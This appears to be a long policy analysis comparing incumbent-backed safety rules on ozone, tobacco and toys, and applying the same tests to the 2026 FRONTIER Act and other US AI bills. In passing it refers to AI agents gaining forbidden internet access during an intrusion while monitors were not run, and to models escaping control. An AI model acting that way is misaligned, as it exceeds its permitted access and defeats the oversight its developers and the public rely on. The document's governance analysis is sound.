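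British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. The following year, DuPont's scientists calculated that growing CFC production would significantly deplete the ozone layer, and the company announced its support for international limits. It expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs. Making them required sophisticated engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars in investment, so few competitors could do it. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, "the only constraint" was the need for a worldwide market for the expensive chemicals, which only governments could create.

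The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required countries to halve CFC production by about the end of the century. DuPont had wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted a complete phase-out in about ten. The company supported the treaty partly because it feared a stricter American law. In March 1988, new measurements showed ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too, and DuPont announced within a week that it would give up CFCs entirely. A DuPont executive testified that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week, which may be true, but the company had already decided in 1986 that its future lay in substitutes. In 1990 governments agreed to a total phase-out by 2000.

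The advantage to incumbents was large. The main winners were fewer than half a dozen big producers, and the main losers were small producers, especially in developing countries, that couldn't compete in the new markets. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* uses DuPont as its example of a company that encouraged new rules because they raised its rivals' costs. This reading of DuPont's motives fits the evidence well, but it doesn't show whether the treaty worked.

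By the best available measure, the limits on ozone-depleting substances worked. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's World Meteorological Organization, reports that these substances have fallen by about a third in the Antarctic stratosphere from their peak around 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continued.

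The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the long-term trend, because the weather changes it so much. According to WMO (2026), the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The missing ozone peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, reaching 10.5 million square miles on September 18. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) attributes this to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates the cold Antarctic air. NASA scientist Paul Newman estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

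Many of the substitutes were hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments agreed to phase them down too in the 2016 Kigali Amendment. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. A rule can pass the test of reducing one danger and still need revision because companies switch to a product that is harmful in another way.

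A less exclusionary alternative was to force DuPont and the other large producers to license the new technology, which developing countries wanted. Governments rejected compulsory licensing in 1990 and instead created a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. Licensing might have kept more producers in business, but it might also have discouraged the investment that made a fast phase-out possible. The treaty therefore passes this test, though less clearly than it passes the test of reducing the danger.

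DuPont also gained less than it had hoped. Electronics companies, which bought the most profitable part of its remaining CFC output, switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning their circuit boards. Although DuPont had supported the rules, Congress taxed the windfall profits from the shrinking supply of CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes that DuPont had planned to sell.

### Why rules that benefit the regulated can last

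The ozone treaty has lasted almost four decades and become stricter several times. Oye and Maxwell (1994) offer an explanation in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, where they argue from a number of environmental cases that regulations work best when they give tangible benefits to the companies they regulate.

Safety rules can arise in two situations, named after Stigler and Olson. In a Stiglerian situation, the regulated companies gain from a rule and lobby for it, while the cost is spread thinly over many people. Nobody has much reason to fight the rule, so it tends to be stable. For example, CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator, so buyers hardly noticed when the chemical became several times more expensive. In an Olsonian situation, a few companies bear the cost and the benefits are spread thinly, so the companies fight the rule and it tends to be unstable.

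Legislators can put Stigler's complaint about regulation to practical use. If a rule would help the public but hurt a few powerful companies, they can compensate those companies to give them a reason not to oppose it. The ozone treaty's fund for developing countries similarly gave governments that might otherwise have stayed out a reason to join.

Durability can matter more than strictness. Suppose one AI safety rule cuts the probability of catastrophe by 15 in 100,000 each year, but the companies it burdens get it repealed after four years. Another cuts the probability by only 10 in 100,000 a year, but the largest developers like it and it lasts twenty years. In total, the stricter rule cuts the probability by roughly 60 in 100,000 and the milder one by roughly 200 in 100,000. The figures are invented, and the milder rule's costs would also continue for twenty years, but someone who compares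 the two bills only as they stand on the day of the vote could easily choose the wrong one.

Incumbent support also helps harmful rules last. The airlines' support helped the Civil Aeronautics Board survive for about four decades. Such support is a good reason to expect a rule to survive, but it doesn't show that the rule should. Oye and Maxwell's argument should therefore apply only once we know whether a rule reduces the danger. If it does, incumbents' support counts in its favor. Otherwise, their support makes the mistake harder to correct.

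### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over cigarettes. Philip Morris, which sold about half the cigarettes in the United States, had supported federal regulation for most of the decade. The next two largest manufacturers, Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the bill, and critics nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after Philip Morris's main brand.

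The nickname had some basis. A company introducing a new tobacco product had to convince the FDA either that it was appropriate for the protection of public health or that it was substantially equivalent to an older one. Products already on sale in February 2007 could stay on the market without this review. The law also restricted advertising, which a new brand needs more than a famous one, and barred companies from claiming that a product was less harmful unless the FDA agreed.

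After studying Philip Morris's internal documents, Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone concluded in 2005 that the company also saw regulation as a way to repair its reputation and improve its position in lawsuits. The law forbade the FDA to ban cigarettes outright or to require that they contain no nicotine. This protected the main product of every manufacturer, including those that opposed the bill.

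Separating fixed from proportional costs helps show where Philip Morris gets its advantage over smaller cigarette makers. The advantage comes from the FDA's review of new products, whose cost depends much less on company size than the agency's fees do. Congress set those fees, which pay for the FDA's tobacco work, at $712 million a year from 2019. It divided them mainly by market share, so Philip Morris pays the most and gains no advantage from them.

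Cigarette makers' market shares hardly changed, and Philip Morris still had a little under half the market in the early 2020s. This fits the complaint that the law froze shares, although they might have been stable anyway in a declining industry with strong brands.

The effect on newcomers is clearest for electronic cigarettes, which the FDA brought under the law in 2016. By the 2020 deadline, more than 500 companies had applied to sell over 6.5 million products, and the agency rejected nearly all of them. By mid-2024 it had authorized 34 e-cigarette products, all belonging to Japan Tobacco or the parent companies of Philip Morris and Reynolds. Thousands of unauthorized products remained on sale, so the law was more effective at excluding small companies that obeyed it than those that didn't.

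The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 20.6 percent in 2009 to 11.6 percent in 2022, a faster decline than in the ten years before the law. But the federal cigarette tax had risen from 39 cents to $1.01 a pack a few weeks before the law passed, and many smokers later switched to e-cigarettes, so we can't attribute the whole decline to the law.

Charles Courtemanche, Makayla Palmer and Michael Pesko estimated in 2017 that the law's ban on flavored cigarettes reduced the probability that a teenager smoked by about 17 percent, though some of the teenagers moved to cigars, pipes and menthol cigarettes. An evaluation funded by the FDA estimated that an advertising campaign paid for by the fees kept about 350,000 young people from starting to smoke between 2014 and 2016. That estimate deserves some skepticism because the agency was evaluating its own campaign, but even a much smaller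 effect would be worthwhile. Smoking kills around 480,000 Americans a year. At $10 million a life, preventing about 71 of those deaths would offset the $712 million in fees.

Weaker competition usually hurts the public by raising prices, but when cigarettes become more expensive, fewer people smoke and some live longer as a result. Keeping out products that might replace cigarettes can have the opposite effect. Rejecting an e-cigarette that would have helped smokers quit leads to more deaths, though rejecting one that would mainly have attracted teenagers may save lives. More than a quarter of high school students were using e-cigarettes in 2019, so the FDA had reason to be cautious.

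The tobacco law reduced the danger and is very likely better than no law. But it fails the comparison with alternatives, because it treated the most dangerous products on the market most leniently. Congress could have required a review of existing cigarettes as well, or created a faster and cheaper review for products that expose people to far fewer toxic chemicals. The menthol exemption that lost the United States its trade case over clove cigarettes had the same weakness.

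### Toy testing after Mattel's recalls

In 2007 Mattel, the largest American toy company, recalled about 20 million toys worldwide. Most had small magnets that could come loose and injure a child who swallowed them, and some had lead in their paint. The year before, a four-year-old in Minnesota had died of lead poisoning after swallowing a charm from a bracelet that another company gave away with its shoes. Parents lost confidence in toys generally, and the large manufacturers, through their trade association, supported a federal testing requirement that might restore it.

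The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 passed almost unanimously. It lowered the limit for lead in paint from 600 to 90 parts per million and limited lead in other parts of children's products to 100 parts per million by 2011. It also restricted phthalates, which soften plastic, and made the industry's voluntary toy standard mandatory. Manufacturers had to have an independent laboratory test their products before selling them.

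That last requirement had no exemption for small manufacturers. The Handmade Toy Alliance, a group of small businesses formed to change the law, said laboratories were charging as much as $4,000 to test one toy. That adds less than half a cent to the cost of each toy for a company that sells a million, but $20 for someone who makes 200 by hand, perhaps more than the toy's price. The German toymaker Selecta stopped selling in the United States at the end of 2008 because of the expense. The evidence about other closures is mostly anecdotal, so the number of businesses lost is uncertain.

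Mattel could avoid paying outside laboratories. The law let a manufacturer use its own laboratory if the Consumer Product Safety Commission found that this protected children at least as well as outside testing and that the laboratory was shielded from pressure from the rest of the company. In August 2009 the commission approved several of Mattel's laboratories. Two months earlier, Mattel and its subsidiary Fisher-Price had agreed to pay a $2.3 million penalty for importing toys that broke the rules on lead paint. Although any manufacturer could apply for the same permission, it was useful only to those that owned a laboratory.

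The law required independent testing because parents couldn't rely on a manufacturer's word. The exemption let Mattel test its own toys, even though its recalls had done the most to prompt the law, while small toymakers with clean safety records still had to pay an outside lab. Mattel's tests may still have been good, since the company knew its toys well and had strong reasons to avoid another recall.

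Toys became safer by at least one measure. Toy recalls fell from 172 in the 2008 fiscal year to 50 in 2009 and 34 in 2011, and recalls because of lead fell from 19 in 2008 to 4 in 2011. Recalls are an imperfect measure because they depend on how hard officials look, and officials looked especially hard in 2008. Much of the fall also came before the commission began enforcing many of the testing requirements, which it postponed several times. Lower lead limits, nervous retailers and the memory of 2007 may explain more of the improvement than the compulsory tests.

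The commission and Congress then reduced the burden on small companies without raising the limits on lead. In 2009 the commission decided that materials such as untreated wood and cotton never contain enough lead to need testing. It also let toymakers rely on tests of components, so one test of a batch of paint could cover every company that used it. In 2011 the House voted 421 to 2 for a law that exempted "small batch" manufacturers from some outside tests. To qualify, a company could have no more than $1 million in annual revenue and make no more than 7,500 units of the product. It still had to obey the limits and get outside tests for the most serious hazards, including lead paint and small parts that could choke a child.

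These changes are strong evidence that the 2008 law failed the comparison with less restrictive alternatives, since Congress and the commission found several within three years. The episode also adds to Oye and Maxwell's account, because the small toymakers were a concentrated group of losers who organized, as Olson would predict, but won only an exemption. The limits on lead, which had much broader support, stayed in place.

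### How the four laws compare

| Law | Advantage for incumbents | Effect on the danger | Less restrictive alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat inspection, 1906 | Probably large at first, then faded | Some reduction, size disputed | Yes: an inspector for any plant that asked |
| Ozone treaty, 1987 | Large for the few firms able to make substitutes | Large reduction, confirmed by measurement | Uncertain: compulsory licensing might have slowed the change |
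| Toy safety, 2008 | Large until the changes of 2009–2011 | Probably some reduction | Yes: component tests and relief for small makers |
| Tobacco, 2009 | Large for brands already on sale | Some reduction, much of the fall in smoking has other causes | Yes: review old products too, with a faster route for safer ones |

The ozone treaty shows that a rule can be good even if the dominant firm profits from it. DuPont expected to make money, small producers lost, and the world avoided a great deal of damage. The other three laws were probably better than nothing, but each excluded more companies than it needed to. In all three, the unnecessary exclusion came from a detail that most voters would never have noticed: how a department assigned its inspectors, which date decided whether a cigarette needed a review, and who had to pay for a laboratory.

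The companies' support is less informative than it looks, because each was choosing between the law and something it feared. The meatpackers feared Beveridge's bill, DuPont a faster American phase-out, Philip Morris endless lawsuits, and Mattel parents who had stopped trusting toys. Newman criticizes this as "playing the defense", but it also explains how a company can sincerely prefer a law to the likely alternative, dislike parts of it and work to turn the rest against its competitors. To interpret an endorsement, we need to know what the company expected to happen if the law did not pass.

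These four cases can't show how often incumbents support good rules, so a legislator can't use them to calculate how much an endorsement should change her mind. The cases are well known partly because the companies' involvement was striking, and a different selection might look much worse. Stigler's oil quotas and the casket laws would fail nearly every test, and the drug amendments of 1962 would be hard to place.

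These dangers were also much easier to measure than the danger from AI. Inspectors could find worms in pork, and laboratories could measure lead in parts per million. Doctors knew roughly how many people died from smoking. The ozone treaty is the closest parallel to AI, because governments signed it before scientists had established what caused the Antarctic hole. But scientists could already measure CFCs in the air, and within months of the signing they had strong evidence from aircraft measurements linking chlorine to the hole. No instrument can measure the risk that an AI system will escape control.

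None of the four dangers was existential. Congress could correct the toy law after three years because its mistakes had harmed businesses without threatening civilization, and the ozone layer can recover over several decades. An existential catastrophe would leave no chance to amend a weak AI law.

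## Applying the tests to the United States AI bills of 2026

Congress has not yet passed a law on catastrophic risks from AI, so it can still correct the mistakes in the pending bills. The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. A Los Angeles Times columnist, in *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026), called it the strongest federal proposal so far but doubted it would fully satisfy either safety advocates or the big technology companies.

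### What the FRONTIER Act requires

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three tiers. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model with more than 10^26 operations. Whether it also belongs to a higher tier depends on the combined revenue and AI spending of the company and its affiliates over the previous 36 months. Companies in the higher tiers have all the duties of the tiers below.

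| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety plan; register; pay for a yearly outside audit; report regularly on risks from internal use |
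| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed assessor, which reports at least every six months |

An auditor checks each year whether the developer followed its own safety plan, while a licensed assessor judges whether the plan is good enough. A developer that promised very little and kept its promise would pass the audit but could fail the assessment. A new official in the Department of Commerce, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would license the assessors.

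The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of any frontier developer's model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without human oversight, or a model escaping control. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the Secretary could renew the final order after making a new finding.

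Finally, the bill would preempt state law, so states could no longer set their own rules requiring AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, submit to outside audits or report incidents.

### What the change of Congress means for the bill

The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

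Unless both chambers approve H.R. 9925 in December, it will expire when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, and its supporters will have to introduce it again. Rebecca Kern, a reporter quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), said Democrats could push for stronger safeguards in 2027 instead of accepting the concessions they had made in this Congress.

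Democrats will decide what comes to a vote in January, but they can't make law alone. Under its current rules, the Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, even with every Democrat in favor. His administration has asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and it told Utah's senate that a state AI safety bill was "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill then died, although a Utah House committee had approved it without dissent.

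Trahan published a summary of her changes on November 19 but not the new text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The tests therefore apply to the July version, with her changes taken into account wherever they would alter the result.

### How far the bill favors incumbents

Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said the bill covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and leaves out startups (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). His claim is mostly true of the bill's expensive duties.

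A company that has just entered the large tier may have about $17 million in annual revenue while spending $333 million a year on AI. The $2 million audit from the earlier illustration would take 12 percent of its revenue but add only 0.6 percent to its AI spending. Spending is the better comparison because a company whose investors have supplied a billion dollars can probably find another two million. If a licensed assessor costs $20 million a year, a company just entering the very large tier would also see its AI spending rise by 0.6 percent. The same fee is 0.03 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $65 billion a year. The rules therefore give incumbents some cost advantage, but not enough to keep out a serious competitor.

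The lowest tier has no minimum revenue or spending, so it will take in smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. The Under Secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them, but not lower them. This is a good safeguard because incumbents who want the rules extended to smaller rivals would have to persuade Congress instead of the agency. It is less helpful if small developers acquire dangerous abilities, since only Congress could bring them into the higher tiers.

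The penalties are harder to defend. Any frontier developer that breaks the disclosure or reporting rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. For a startup with $10 million in annual revenue, ten days at the maximum would cost a full year's revenue. A company with $65 billion in revenue could pay the maximum every day for a year and lose less than 0.6 percent of it. A court might well be lenient with the startup, but its investors can't count on that. Setting the maximum as a percentage of revenue, like the GDPR's 4 percent, would reduce the threat to small companies and increase it for large ones.

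### Whether a newcomer could find an assessor

Developers that are already very large when the bill becomes law would have a year to hire an assessor, starting when the Department of Commerce first licenses one with room for a client. A company that became very large later would have only 90 days, with no exception if every assessor were fully booked. If it hired one six months after that deadline, it could owe up to $180 million.

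The newcomer could still sell its models in the meantime, because the bill doesn't make release depend on an assessment. It would also have earned more than $5 billion over three years by then. So a shortage of assessors would hurt a rising challenger to the incumbents more than it would hurt a startup.

Medium-sized developers could have trouble finding auditors too. Their yearly auditors wouldn't need a license, but would need experience working with experts in frontier model safety, whom the licensed assessors will also want to hire. Suppose there are 120 such experts, and the assessors of five very large developers employ 20 each. The remaining 20 could form four teams of five and, at three months per audit, complete 16 audits a year. If each assessor then hired three more experts, the one remaining team could complete only four. If ten medium-sized developers needed audits, six would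 break the law because no auditor was available.

Licenses may be hard to get. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. These conditions protect the public from assessors that are incompetent or friendly to the industry, but they could leave very few assessors to choose from. The bill lets an assessor subcontract specialized work to other organizations, which should help somewhat.

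*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on LessWrong, lists the work that would fall to the Under Secretary, including writing rules for safety plans and assessors, issuing licenses, registering developers and reviewing every incident report. Three sets of rules would be due within 180 days. If the office fell behind on licenses, the largest developers would benefit, because their duty to hire an assessor would not begin until a year after the first license was issued.

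The bill also requires Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, to report every year on the number of assessors, their capacity, their independence and any barriers that keep new ones out. The first report would be due within a year after the bill becomes law. Congress could learn of a shortage from these reports, but they would do nothing to end it. Newcomers would be better protected if the bill suspended the penalty while no assessor has room and had government staff examine the company's safety plan in the meantime.

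### Whether the bill reduces the danger

The bill covers most of the companies that currently create the danger, but it has a gap. A developer enters the large tier only if it meets both the revenue and spending conditions, so a company with no revenue stays in the lowest tier however much it spends. Safe Superintelligence, which has no product, could spend $20 billion without having to publish a safety plan or pay for an audit, though it would have to report serious incidents and the Secretary could order it to stop. Removing the revenue condition from the large tier would close the gap and would add only companies that had spent at least a billion dollars on AI.

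Many of the duties apply to internal use, and the emergency orders also cover models still in development, so the bill fits the Hugging Face intrusion better than a law about testing before release. The assessor would examine a company's monitoring and could demand records and interviews, so it might have discovered that OpenAI wasn't running its monitors on the hacking tests. The company would also have to report a "loss of control" within 72 hours, which might have covered the agents' first forbidden internet access in May. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so the company would be the first to judge whether one had happened. Lau and colleagues note that Trahan's rewrite would expand incident reporting.

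The bill is weakest in what it requires after a warning. When an assessor finds a safety plan inadequate, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. The assessor then gives an opinion on whether this is enough, and the developer passes the opinion to the government. None of these steps expressly requires the developer to fix the problem. The Secretary can stop the model only once the risk is imminent, which may be too late.

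Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed this model of licensed assessors, welcomed the bill but asked for powers to make companies close gaps earlier. Fathom takes no money from corporations, including AI developers, but it has a stake in Congress adopting its idea, so its criticism is more informative than its praise. Trahan's revisions would answer that criticism by letting officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards.

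Another weakness is the standard assessors would apply. A developer's precautions are "acceptable" if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its model to cure several diseases could use this standard to justify a lot of risk. The standard might also favor the first developer to market. If an assessor counts only benefits that the public doesn't already have, an entrant with an equally good model would have to show a lower risk than the incumbent did, as with the second drug in Carpenter's model.

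Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that each developer would choose its own assessor. This creates the same temptation that credit rating agencies faced before 2008. The bill offers some protection. The assessor must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften it first. The government must also revoke an assessor's license if models it approved turn out to be unacceptably risky, unless the assessor had warned about the problem and the developer ignored its advice. But people harmed by a model generally couldn't sue a careless assessor, because the bill protects assessors from lawsuits except over willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

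Even a modest effect might be worth the cost. Suppose that five very large developers each pay $20 million a year for assessors and ten large ones each pay $2 million a year for audits. Compliance then costs $1.2 billion over ten years. If lost competition adds $10 billion, and the possible loss is the $3,400 trillion used earlier, the law breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.3 in 100,000. In the earlier example, a law that led developers to hold back a model after only one bad report in ten cut the risk by 2 in 100,000, about six times the break-even figure.

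That calculation depends on disasters far larger than the smallest ones the bill covers. At $10 million a life, preventing 51 deaths is worth $510 million, less than half the cost of compliance. The calculation also compares the bill with having no law, but three large states already have one.

### The state laws the bill would displace

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 as the laws the preemption clause targets. The Illinois law will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Suppose these state laws together would lower the probability of catastrophe by 3 in 100,000, and the federal bill would lower it by 2 in 100,000. Replacing the state laws would then raise the probability by 1 in 100,000, an expected loss of $34 billion. If the federal bill instead lowered it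 by 10 in 100,000, replacing them would be a large improvement. Licensed assessors and emergency orders are good reasons to expect the federal bill to do better, provided that the Department of Commerce uses them.

Three details of the clause should worry a legislator who otherwise likes the bill. The first is that it would take effect immediately, although developers would have a year to publish their safety plans and arrange their first audits. For much of that year, California couldn't enforce its own requirement for a safety plan and the federal one wouldn't yet apply. Congress could easily fix this by letting each state duty continue until its federal replacement begins.

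The clause also protects companies that the bill doesn't regulate, because it covers anyone who builds an AI model, not just frontier developers. A small company that trained a specialized biology model with a tenth of the computing power in the threshold would have no duties under the federal bill, and no state could make it disclose what it knew about the model's catastrophic risks. This would spare small companies some paperwork, but it would leave a gap that neither level of government could easily fill.

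The displacement is also permanent. A longer draft that the sponsors released in June, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked a wider range of state AI laws but only for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The version introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives covers fewer subjects and has no end date. Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of the Utah bill, objected to the June draft by saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His objection applies with more force to a permanent ban.

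At the same event, Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association for technology companies, argued that conflicting state rules are especially hard on small businesses. That may be true of state AI laws in general, but California and New York impose their heaviest duties on catastrophic risk only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so most of the savings from displacing those duties would go to large developers. His association estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, based on the association's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws broadly, so it is of little use for judging the three subjects in this bill.

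Trahan's rewrite would replace the ban with a floor. States could keep or pass laws that protect people more than the federal law, which would override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that somebody would have to decide which laws are "more protective". A floor could also make a medium-sized developer pay for several slightly different audits, which incumbents could afford more easily. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring every state to accept the federal audit report on the subjects it covers, while letting states ask for more information.

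### Who influenced the draft

Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, credited "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving the bill. He didn't mention companies, but they may have influenced the bill indirectly. Kern told Broadband Breakfast that Anthropic and OpenAI had helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed. She therefore expected less industry resistance to a federal law modeled on them.

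The changes between June and July don't all favor the same side. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the June draft, says that all large frontier developers would have had to hire licensed assessors. The July bill requires this only of the very large ones, whereas an incumbent hoping to burden smaller rivals would want the opposite. But the companies also gained permanent preemption, and the section on whistleblowers disappeared. That section may have moved to another bill, since the sponsors split the June draft into separate bills.

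Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, the permanent preemption is no more than suspicious unless there is evidence that a developer worked to get it. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said that both the large developers and the safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits. Yandle would expect such a coalition, but it would form as readily around a good bill as a bad one.

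### How the bill does on each test

| Test | Result for H.R. 9925 as introduced | Fact that would change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent advantage | Small for startups, larger for a company entering the top tier | Assessors have no room for new clients |
| Reduction of danger | Probably some, but little power to act before a risk is imminent | Officials can order earlier corrections |
| Displaced state law | Could cancel the benefit | Congress adopts a floor, or states repeal their laws |
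| Industry's part in the drafting | Indirect influence likely, capture unproven | Records show a developer obtained the permanent preemption |
| Less restrictive alternatives | Better versions exist, mostly with small changes | The changes would let dangerous developers escape |

The FRONTIER Act is far less exclusionary than some of its competitors. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington, has proposed a National AI Charter Act under which AI companies would need a federal charter, renewable every ten years. A company valued at $1 billion or more would also need the approval of Congress. Many startups reach that value before they have much revenue, and they would then have to win over legislators whom the incumbents have lobbied for years. Her plan would also restrict incumbents, though, by forbidding a company to own both the computing infrastructure and the AI systems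 running on it. It also calls for tests of high-risk systems in isolated government facilities. The FRONTIER Act lacks these tests, but Congress could adopt them without the charters.

A legislator voting on the July text would face a close decision, because permanent preemption might reduce safety as much as the assessors improve it. The bill would be much easier to support if it included a floor and the power to order corrections. Neither change would shut out competitors, apart from the cost of extra state audits.

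### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's principles

According to Baker Botts, the draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October would require the government to go to court before halting a dangerous model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could order a halt without going to court first. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it, and no court could review it until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional claims.

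Going to court takes time that officials may not have, but a mistaken or vindictive first order from the Secretary could keep a company's model off the market for 45 days. A startup with one model and two months of cash might not survive that, though an incumbent with several models would. Anthropic has reason to fear such a power after its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its AI, so requiring a judge's approval protects it as well as its smaller competitors. Congress could let the Secretary stop a model immediately but require a judge's approval within three days, which would preserve most of the speed and much of the protection.

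The principles that Amodei published on November 30 are closer to Trahan's rewrite than to the July bill, because they would mostly let states go further than federal law. Amodei also proposes that companies wait before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, and the July bill has no similar requirement. Trahan's rewrite addresses the same danger with milder requirements: disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

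Whether the wait would help or hurt entrants depends on what "much more capable" means. If a new model is compared with the best model from any company, only the leader would have to wait, which would slow Anthropic, and its rivals could catch up. If a new model is compared with the same company's previous one, a company that was catching up quickly might have to wait even though its model was still behind the leader's, which could protect Anthropic.

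Eric Miller and David Sacks suspect Amodei's proposals of protecting incumbents, while the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) worries that companies could game the required risk reports. These criticisms are compatible because they concern different parts of the plan. Compulsory tests exclude competitors if the threshold is too low, and the public isn't protected by risk reports if nobody can reject a bad one. The FRONTIER Act's tiers are a reasonable answer to Miller's criticism. Its licensed assessors partly answer Mowshowitz's, since they can call a safety plan inadequate but can't make the company change it.

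### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

In July 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called the company's legislative strategy "reverse federalism". He argued that if states pass similar laws, they can create a national standard before Congress acts. OpenAI and Anthropic both took part in negotiations over the Illinois law.

Similar state laws with high thresholds exclude hardly anyone. They even help entrants, who can write one safety plan and use it in every state. By contrast, the licensing agency that Altman proposed in 2023 could have kept new companies out of the market.

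OpenAI's newer approach risks producing a standard that is too weak. If several states copy a law that the largest developers helped to write, and Congress then adopts it and forbids states to go further, a state could no longer require earlier audits or cover a company with no revenue. Small developers would have little to complain about, so the usual sign of a self-serving rule would be missing, even though the public would have lost the stronger law.

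Anthropic's ideas could also hinder competition or protect the public too little. Independent testing with a low threshold would burden its smaller rivals, while a court hearing before every halt could leave the public exposed to a model that was already out of control. A legislator who looked only for barriers to entry would miss the second problem, as well as the harm from preemption in the FRONTIER Act, which comes from removing rules for the largest developers rather than adding costs for small ones.

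## Why the tests can fail to give an answer

Two legislators could apply every test to the FRONTIER Act, agree about what each clause does and still vote differently. One might think that permanently blocking state laws would reduce safety more than the licensed assessors would improve it. The other might think the opposite, and neither could prove their view. If this happens often, the tests are less useful than they look.

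### Whether independent raters agree

One way to find out would be to have several people score the same bills separately and compare their answers. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) come closest to this in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, but they report no figures for agreement between human raters. They built a tool that scores AI policies on safety, national security, civil rights, antitrust and industrial policy, and interviewed 24 experts about its design. Testing requirements, for example, make up 25 percent of the safety score, but the experts found such weights too abstract to criticize as numbers.

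The tool measures how much a policy is about a subject, not whether the policy would work. It can't distinguish clauses that require something from clauses that restrict it or exempt companies from it. A bill that exempted every developer from testing could therefore score high on testing.

Carvão and colleagues compared six commercial language models, giving each the same instructions. The models identified the same main subject for a policy but differed on how strongly the policy addressed it. DeepSeek's model gave the AI provisions of an American defense law a national security score of 38.75 out of 100, while Google's gave them 71.3. This doesn't show that people would disagree as much, and different instructions might have brought the models' scores closer together. The result is still discouraging, because identifying a bill's subject is much easier than judging whether the bill would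 prevent a catastrophe.

People agree fairly well on simpler tasks. When four members of Tran and colleagues' team marked the citations in a sample of public comments, their agreement was 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A similar trial with AI bills would be inexpensive. If ten raters answered separate questions about cost, danger and alternatives, their answers would show whether they disagreed about facts, which more research might settle, or about what matters most.

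### No agreed public interest

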